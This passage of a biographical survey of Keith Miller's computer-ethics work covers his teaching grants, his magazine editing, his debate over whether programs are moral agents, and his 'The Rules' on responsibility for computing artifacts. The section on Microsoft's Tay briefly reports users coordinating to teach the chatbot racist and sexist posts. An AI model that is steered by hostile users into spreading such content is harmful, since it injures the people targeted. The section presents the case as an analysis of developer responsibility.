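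Few computer scientists had any training in ethics, so Miller ran workshops for them with the philosopher Deborah Johnson each summer from 1994 to 1996, with money from the US National Science Foundation (NSF). A larger project followed, for which Miller lists an NSF grant of $417,422 from 2000 to 2003. Moskal, King and colleagues report in *Preparing to Teach Computer Ethics* that this project held three summer workshops for university teachers and produced web materials to go with Johnson's textbook. Miller also gave workshops with Gotterbarn at the main American conference on computer science education from 1993 until at least 2016.

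Most of this work was based on the assumption that teaching ethics does some good. Michael Loui, an electrical and computer engineer at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, recalls telling a panel in 1998 that engineers who had studied ethics could name a conflict of interest, see other people's points of view and reason from earlier cases (Loui, 2024, *In the Footsteps of the Pioneers*). He acknowledges that he had no evidence for this at the time.

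In 2011 Miller and Loui set out to test whether learning ethics makes students better at technical work. The NSF gave them $183,603 over two years. University of Illinois Springfield's *UIS receives major National Science Foundation grant to study ethics* (2011) quotes Miller's prediction that replacing some technical lessons with professional ethics would improve scores on technical tests, because students "will be motivated to study harder". He also expected such courses to attract more women. The team included teachers from Springfield and a community college, and an assessment specialist from the Colorado School of Mines.

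*Can ethics improve your work skills?* (Gudeman, 2013) describes the design. All students would take the same experimental online computer science course, half with ethics lessons early on and half with them near the end. About two-thirds of the way through, before the second group reached the ethics lessons, everyone would take a technical test. Loui called the hypothesis "rather audacious".

The design has a clear advantage over comparing students who chose an ethics course with students who did not, since keen students may be more likely to choose one. If the ethics lessons replaced technical ones, the early group would take the test after less technical teaching, so even a tie would mean that the change had not lowered its score. The main risk is having too few students. With 50 in each half, the comparison would miss a real difference of a quarter of a standard deviation about three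 times in four.

The team does not appear to have published any results. Miller and three colleagues presented the project at a conference showcase in March 2012, but the team was still creating the course in February 2013, and Miller's list of peer-reviewed work includes no paper on the outcome. Many universities have since added ethics lessons to their computing courses, but careful evaluation has lagged behind.

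Such lessons are also easy to lose. Loui recalls that his department added a week of ethics to a second-year computing course in the early 2000s, but that it disappeared when colleagues reorganised the courses in 2012–13. He was on sabbatical at the time and never learned why.

### Editing *IEEE Technology and Society Magazine*

Loui and Miller also knew each other through the IEEE Society on Social Implications of Technology. At its 2001 symposium they read aloud the two main parts in *The Sunshine Borgs*, a play about ethical problems in computing. The society publishes *IEEE Technology and Society Magazine*, a quarterly in which engineers, lawyers, philosophers and others write about how technology affects people. The magazine prints peer-reviewed papers, commentary, book reviews and interviews. Miller became its senior associate editor in 2007 and editor-in-chief in 2008.

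Miller gives 2011 as the end of his editorship. His website also lists *IEEE Technology and Society Magazine is Going Green* (Miller, 2012), but this is consistent with that date because the piece ran under the heading "SSIT BOG Message", which marks it as a message from the society's board of governors and not an editor's column. Katina Michael of the University of Wollongong in Australia succeeded him. The IEEE Society on Social Implications of Technology announced that her second three-year term would end in December 2017, so her first must have begun in January 2012. Miller was later chair of the magazine's editorial board (IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, 2013).

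The clearest change under Miller was a wider range of authors. In *Reflecting on the Contribution of T&S Magazine to the IEEE* (2017), published in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, Michael credits him with leading the effort to make the magazine international. Between 2010 and 2015, 37% of its authors came from the United States, 30% from Europe, Africa and the Middle East, and 26% from Asia and the Pacific. Miller had left before most of that period, and there are no comparable figures from before 2008, so his share of the change is hard to separate from Michael's.

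While Miller was editor, the magazine's subjects included sustainability, engineering education, privacy, trust and humanitarian engineering, which applies technical skills to the needs of poor or stricken communities. Ohio State's *Passino guest editor for IEEE Technology and Society Magazine’s Special Issue* (2010) announced the first part, dated winter 2009, of a special issue on humanitarian engineering and volunteering. In May 2011 Miller chaired the society's annual symposium, which regularly supplies papers for a special issue.

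His own editorials had titles such as "The engineer, the dancer, and the severed head" and "Yesterday's flashpoint, tomorrow's accepted wisdom". From 2008 he was also associate editor for ethics at *IT Professional*, a magazine for people who run computer systems. Miller's *Editorials and Columns* lists pieces in the magazine about lies on the internet, machines that fool people and whether ethical behaviour is good for business.

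## Responsibility for computing artifacts and artificial agents

The codes that Miller helped write assume that when a program does harm, some person can be held responsible. By the early 2000s some philosophers doubted this, because programs were beginning to learn and to act without supervision. Miller has argued ever since that people remain responsible. He made this argument with Deborah Johnson, with the computer scientists Frances Grodzinsky and Marty Wolf, and with Jason Borenstein and Joseph Herkert, who write on engineering ethics.

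In *Angels and artifacts* (2005), Miller and Larson examined the idea of artificial moral agents from a software developer's point of view. Miller had attended a workshop by Johnson on the agency of artifacts the year before.

### Whether a program can be a moral agent

Floridi and Sanders argued in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004) that a program can be a moral agent without free will, mental states or responsibility. It has to respond to its surroundings, change its state without a prompt, and change the rules that govern how its state changes. Whether it meets these conditions depends on the "level of abstraction", the set of features an observer chooses to describe.

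The user of a spam filter sees it react to new mail, re-sort old mail overnight and gradually change how it sorts, so at the user's level it meets all three conditions. The programmer sees a fixed procedure that updates a table of word scores, and may see no change in the rules. Floridi and Sanders treat morality as a threshold on what the observer can measure. If the threshold is that the filter must never hide a doctor's message, a filter that hides one is evil in their sense, regardless of how much it understands.

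They did not think programs could be responsible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, they separated responsibility from accountability and compared programs to dogs. An owner can correct a dog that damages property without thinking it is morally responsible, and an engineer can likewise modify or delete a program that behaves badly.

Johnson and Miller (2008), in *Un-making artificial moral agents*, replied that levels of abstraction cannot settle the question, because people choose the level to suit a purpose. A level that leaves out the people behind a program may help predict what the program will do, but it is dangerous to use when deciding who is responsible for it. They concluded that descriptions of computer systems should keep the systems connected to the humans who create and deploy them.

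Johnson had laid the groundwork in 2006. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she held that programs carry the intentions of their designers and users but have none of their own, since they lack mental states and the freedom to act. She wanted moral evaluation to cover the designer, the artifact and the user together. Anyone who blames only the filter overlooks that somebody decided how aggressive it should be and somebody switched it on at a clinic.

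The best reply is that it may not be fair to blame any human. A hundred people may each have done competent work on the filter, and perhaps none could have foreseen the lost message. Floridi and Sanders feared that people who insist on a human culprit will assign responsibility "at any cost". Their approach lets engineers fix the program without first settling who was at fault. They could add that Johnson and Miller also chose their level of abstraction for a purpose, which was its effect on how people behave.

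This is a good reason to call programs agents when the aim is to repair them. But a person still has to set the threshold, delete the program and make amends to the patient. Neither side holds programs responsible, so much of the dispute is about whether the word "agent" gives people an excuse. It sometimes does. The AI researcher Joanna Bryson describes a speaker at a 2016 symposium who insisted that anyone who held him responsible for his Twitter bots did not understand agency (Bryson, 2016, *Bot authoring is not tool building*). Floridi has kept to the original position and restated it in *Artificial agents and their moral nature*.

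### Designers of programs that learn

The same volume of *Ethics and Information Technology* carried a second reply to Floridi and Sanders. In *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008) asked whether a program that changes its own programming can become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible for it.

They imagined an agent controlled by a table, and compared cases where the agent can and cannot modify that table. If the table is fixed, a user may take the agent for an independent actor, but the designer can see that it is not. They concluded that such an agent is not a moral agent and that the designer bears full responsibility. They argued that the designer keeps "strong moral responsibility" even at the other extreme, where an agent can rewrite its whole table, learns, and meets every condition that Floridi and Sanders set.

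The 2008 paper holds the agent's designer, buyers and trainers, and anyone who deploys it, responsible for avoiding harm. Not knowing what the agent would do does not excuse them, because releasing it in ignorance is itself an ethical lapse.

In 2011 the same three went further and wrote that they preferred artificial agents to be "boringly predictable". They thought that in almost all situations the duty to protect the public should restrict self-modifying code and limit the use of neural networks, which learn from examples and are hard for even their developers to interpret. The industry instead adopted neural networks, which now underlie most of what people call AI.

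Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017) also objected to loose talk about machine ethics. In one experiment, a simulated robot tried to stop simulated humans from falling into a hole, and the publicity suggested that it was making ethical decisions. *This "Ethical Trap" is for Roboticists, Not Robots* called this misleading. The robot chose between options, but Miller and his coauthors think a decision is ethical only if it is part of how the agent develops ethical expertise.

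### The Rules

Miller's most practical work on responsibility began at a workshop on 3–4 March 2010. The Poynter Center, an ethics centre at Indiana University, had invited about 40 people to discuss pervasive and autonomous technology. *The rules* (Davis, Miller and Wolkenstein, 2011) reports that the workshop's director, Ken Pimple, suggested a set of principles for such technology. Miller thought that principles for computing artifacts in general had to come first, and started writing what he hoped would be a short document, which he jokingly called the "manifesto".

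Miller sent early drafts to Johnson, Herkert and the psychologist Chuck Huff, and then to more and more people. The first version had two principles, the next had three "rules", and version 27 had five. In May 2010 he sent version 19 to everyone from the workshop, and in July he sent version 22 to 77 people. Anyone who agreed could sign, and the signatories controlled later changes. As coordinator, Miller collected their suggestions, combined them into a new draft and sent it round. Miller (2011), in *Moral Responsibility for Computing Artifacts*, describes the founding group as philosophers, computer scientists, practitioners and lawyers. By 2012 more than 50 people from nine countries had signed.

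Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2012), in *Moral Responsibility for Computing Artifacts*, print the five rules of version 27. In paraphrase:

1. People who design, develop or deploy a computing artifact are morally responsible for it and for its foreseeable effects. They share this responsibility with each other and with those who knowingly use it as part of a sociotechnical system, which is the technology together with the people, institutions and practices around it.
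2. Nobody's responsibility shrinks simply because more people become involved. Each person answers for the artifact's behaviour and effects as far as that person could reasonably foresee them.
3. People who knowingly use an artifact are morally responsible for that use.
4. Nobody can responsibly design, develop, deploy or use an artifact without a reasonable effort to take its sociotechnical systems into account.
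5. People who design, develop, deploy, promote or evaluate an artifact should not deceive users about it, its foreseeable effects or the systems around it, either openly or by implication.

Unlike the professional codes, The Rules belong to no organisation and also cover ordinary users. Rule 3 applies to people who use software "knowingly". Attackers often install software on strangers' computers without the owners' knowledge and use those machines to flood a website with traffic, so the attackers are responsible. In 2010, supporters of WikiLeaks chose to install such software on their own computers to attack financial companies that had cut ties with the site. Grodzinsky and colleagues hold these volunteers responsible under Rule 3 because they took part knowingly.

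Rule 2 addresses what the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called the problem of "many hands". In the 1980s a radiation machine, the Therac-25, gave six patients massive overdoses and contributed to the deaths of three. The causes included software errors, poor testing, a bad interface, exaggerated claims of reliability and weak investigation of early reports. Investigators found it hard to blame any one person, because each failure might not have been fatal without the others.

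Each person who works on a computing artifact can have the full duty to take care and to explain their actions afterwards, however many colleagues they have. A programmer who notices a dangerous error has the same reason to fix it in a team of twenty as in a team of ten, because they can fix it in either. A tester who skips a test is likewise just as responsible in the larger team. A company therefore cannot halve everyone's responsibility by doubling the size of the team. Compensation does have to be divided, since victims should not collect the full amount from each person.

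Under Rule 2, people can be responsible to different degrees, depending on what they could foresee. A junior programmer who could not have known how a hospital would use the machine is less responsible than the manager who did know. A large team can also make an effect harder for each member to foresee, so adding people may still indirectly reduce each member's responsibility. Rule 4 partly offsets this by requiring members to make a reasonable effort to find out how others will use their work.

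### Microsoft's Tay

On 23 March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot meant to pick up human habits of speech from Twitter users. It was soon posting racist, sexist and anti-Semitic messages, and Microsoft shut it down within 24 hours. Wolf, Miller and Grodzinsky (2017), in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, argued that the failure came from the nature of "learning software", their term for any program that changes itself in response to its interactions. The paper gives enough facts to apply The Rules, though it does not discuss them.

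Under Rule 1, Microsoft is responsible for the effects it could foresee. Peter Lee of Microsoft said the company had built filters, run extensive user studies and stress-tested Tay, but a group of users had exploited a vulnerability in a coordinated attack. Microsoft may not have foreseen that attack. Wolf and colleagues reply that it should have expected unexpected behavior from Tay, because software that learns from the public always has this kind of weakness. Bryson also thought Microsoft should have known better, since the state of the art was already higher, but credited the company for owning its mistake.

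Under Rule 2, the attackers' involvement does not reduce Microsoft's responsibility, and Lee accepted "full responsibility" for not foreseeing the possibility of such an attack. The attackers are also responsible under Rule 3 because they knew what they were teaching Tay to say, but users who merely chatted with it did nothing wrong.

Microsoft did worst on Rule 4. Tay encountered strangers who enjoy corrupting a company's product in front of an audience, and it could not judge whether the people talking to it were credible. Wolf and colleagues contrast Tay with Candid, a social network whose learning software scored users' posts and held back the worst. Candid's software also learned from conversation, but it published nothing of its own, so a mistake affected one user rather than a large public.

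They also think human monitoring would have kept every offensive message from the public. That would be true only if someone approved each message before Tay posted it. Approving every message is feasible for a one-day trial but hardly for a service with millions of users.

The case under Rule 5 is weaker. Tay's account said it was a bot, but its profile picture, which appeared beside every message, showed a young woman. Wolf and colleagues call this an attempt at implicit deception. In 2015 they proposed that developers avoid all deception unless they can justify it case by case, and Microsoft offered no justification. But the picture probably had little to do with the harm, since the people who set out to corrupt Tay presumably knew it was a bot.

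The 2017 paper ends with four demands about software that learns from the public. Developers should control the environment in which it first learns, be open about what is not known about it, and test and filter it more, and for longer, than other software before it affects outsiders. The fourth demand is for better law and something like the review boards that approve university research on human subjects. Tay's users had not volunteered for an experiment, and neither had the lorry driver in a fatal 2016 crash with a Tesla on autopilot. The paper uses the crash to show that one person's consent does not cover everyone else on the road.

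### Enforcement, foresight and learning

Nobody can enforce The Rules, and a signatory who breaks them loses nothing. Davis and colleagues acknowledged in 2011 that people questioned the authority of The Rules. Grodzinsky and colleagues describe The Rules as an attempt to change people's minds, and suggest that society should trust neither people who act irresponsibly nor their artifacts. Withdrawing trust works as a sanction only when buyers can see who behaved badly and can go elsewhere, which they often cannot. The call for law and review boards after Tay suggests that Miller and his co-authors did not think persuasion was enough.

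Another difficulty is that people use technology in ways its makers never imagined. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks whether phone manufacturers should have anticipated that phones would be used in roadside bombs. The Rules limit responsibility to what a person could reasonably foresee. Grodzinsky and colleagues add that people who plan to use an artifact in an unusual way should first ask its creator about it, but bombers will not do that.

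In 2019 Wolf, Miller and Grodzinsky offered a better answer in a paper on "downstream" uses of software. They named five features that help decide whether a developer shares responsibility: how close the software is to the hardware, how risky it is, how sensitive its data are, how much the developer knows about or controls its future users, and whether its purpose is general or special. A maker of ordinary phones sells a general-purpose product and has little control over its buyers, so it bears little or no responsibility for the bomb. A company that sells targeting software to an army bears more, because its product has a special purpose and it knows who will use it.

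Learning software poses the hardest problem. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that there is a growing "responsibility gap", because it is unfair to blame people for machines they can neither predict nor control. Johnson and Noorman (2014) reply in *Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents* that complexity alone cannot create such a gap. They argue that it will appear only if people decide to release machines without knowing how they will behave and without assigning anyone to answer for them. They also cite The Rules as an earlier effort to allocate responsibility clearly. After Tay, Miller and his co-authors wrote more bluntly that "ignorance of a program's future behavior is no excuse".

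That works well against a careless company but is less convincing against a careful one that tests a useful program for years, discloses what it does not know, and still causes a harm nobody predicted. Such a company should explain itself, pay, and repair the program, but it does not seem to deserve the same blame as Microsoft. The Rules would be clearer if they separated the duty to answer for an outcome from guilt for it.

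What counts as carelessness also changes with experience. The encyclopedia discusses a programmer who released an early computer worm that spread much faster than he expected. His surprise was a better excuse then than it would be today. Miller and his co-authors had published their warnings about learning agents in 2008 and 2011, so Microsoft had little excuse for being surprised in 2016.

Miller's work with Borenstein and Herkert applies these ideas to engineers inside large organisations. In an article on self-driving cars, published online in 2017, they argue that ethicists have concentrated too much on dilemmas involving individual cars. They say designers and policymakers also need to consider how large numbers of these cars will affect each other and the traffic system, and they recommend The Rules as a guide. Their 2020 article on the Boeing 737 MAX examines two crashes that killed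 346 people after Boeing added flight control software and told pilots too little about it. They argue that engineers at Boeing and at the US aviation regulator had ethical responsibilities as individuals, and that engineering courses should teach moral courage. Because such courage achieves little if managers can ignore it, they also want large organisations to give engineers a stronger voice and professional societies to do more about ethics.

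### Generative AI and later writing

Miller has continued to write about AI since chatbots became common, often with the same co-authors. In 2024 he, Wolf and Grodzinsky returned to the definition of trust they had used since 2011. In their model, trusting means delegating something that matters to another party, at some risk and in the hope of gain. The model distinguishes eight kinds of trust, based on whether each party is human or artificial and whether they meet in person or electronically. Generative AI undermines this scheme because someone who receives a fluent message may not know whether a person wrote it, and so cannot tell which kind of trust applies. They revised their definition and model accordingly, and again stressed that developers are responsible for the effects of what they make, however sophisticated it is.

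Miller also lists a 2024 article with Grodzinsky and Wolf on emerging AI applications, subtitled "Harms are Happening". In 2008 and 2011, the three had written mainly about future dangers. Two of his columns with Voas, "Algorithms as Defendants?" (2024) and "Data feudalism and e-Personhood—Are we becoming digital serfs?" (2025), concern legal and social standing. The first title returns to the 2008 question of whether a program can be held responsible for its actions, now in legal terms. The second suggests as much concern for people who lose control of their data as for the status of machines.

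Johnson remains a central influence on Miller. He records in *Keith Miller Book Contributions and Web Collections* that he assisted her with the fourth edition of her textbook *Computer Ethics* in 2009. He also contributed a chapter, "Algorithmic Accountability Gets the Deborah Johnson Treatment", to a 2025 volume on her work that Noorman co-edited. Algorithmic accountability concerns who must explain and answer for decisions that people make with algorithms or leave to them, a question close to the one he and Johnson argued about in 2008.

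Miller has hardly changed his central claim that humans are responsible for their machines, but he has had to adapt his practical advice. In 2011 he and his co-authors wanted to limit neural networks, and by 2024 they were revising their account of trust to fit products that run on them. Their definition of learning software also needs an update because it depends on the software changing through interaction. Most chatbots do their main learning before release and do not change their networks during a conversation, so the definition only partly covers them. They can still surprise their makers, which was the reason for the extra duties attached to learning software.

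### Armed robots and the singularity

In November 2010, Miller gave a talk on the ethics of unmanned systems at a Canadian industry conference with Ronald Arkin, a roboticist known for proposals to program military robots to obey the rules of war. The following month, he told the University of Illinois Springfield that "there are killer robots" and that many of them had "the ability to pull the trigger". He said that manufacturers had so far been reluctant to let machines fire on their own, but the trend worried him, and he mentioned the *Terminator* films. In 2022, he and N. Kshetri published an article on whether autonomous weapons improve security or increase threats.

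In the same 2010 interview he spoke of learning to live with "intelligent beings that aren't carbon based like us". This wording is looser than in his published work, where he resists treating machines as moral agents.

A week before the Canadian conference, Miller had spoken by Skype to a meeting in Suceava, Romania, on "the engineered singularity". The singularity is a hypothetical point at which machines become more intelligent than people, who can then no longer predict or control progress. According to its title, the talk viewed the singularity from three perspectives in information ethics. Miller has no known later public statements on superintelligence or human extinction. Neither subject appears in the titles on his list of talks, which ends in December 2024, or on his list of peer-reviewed publications, though he may have discussed them under other titles.
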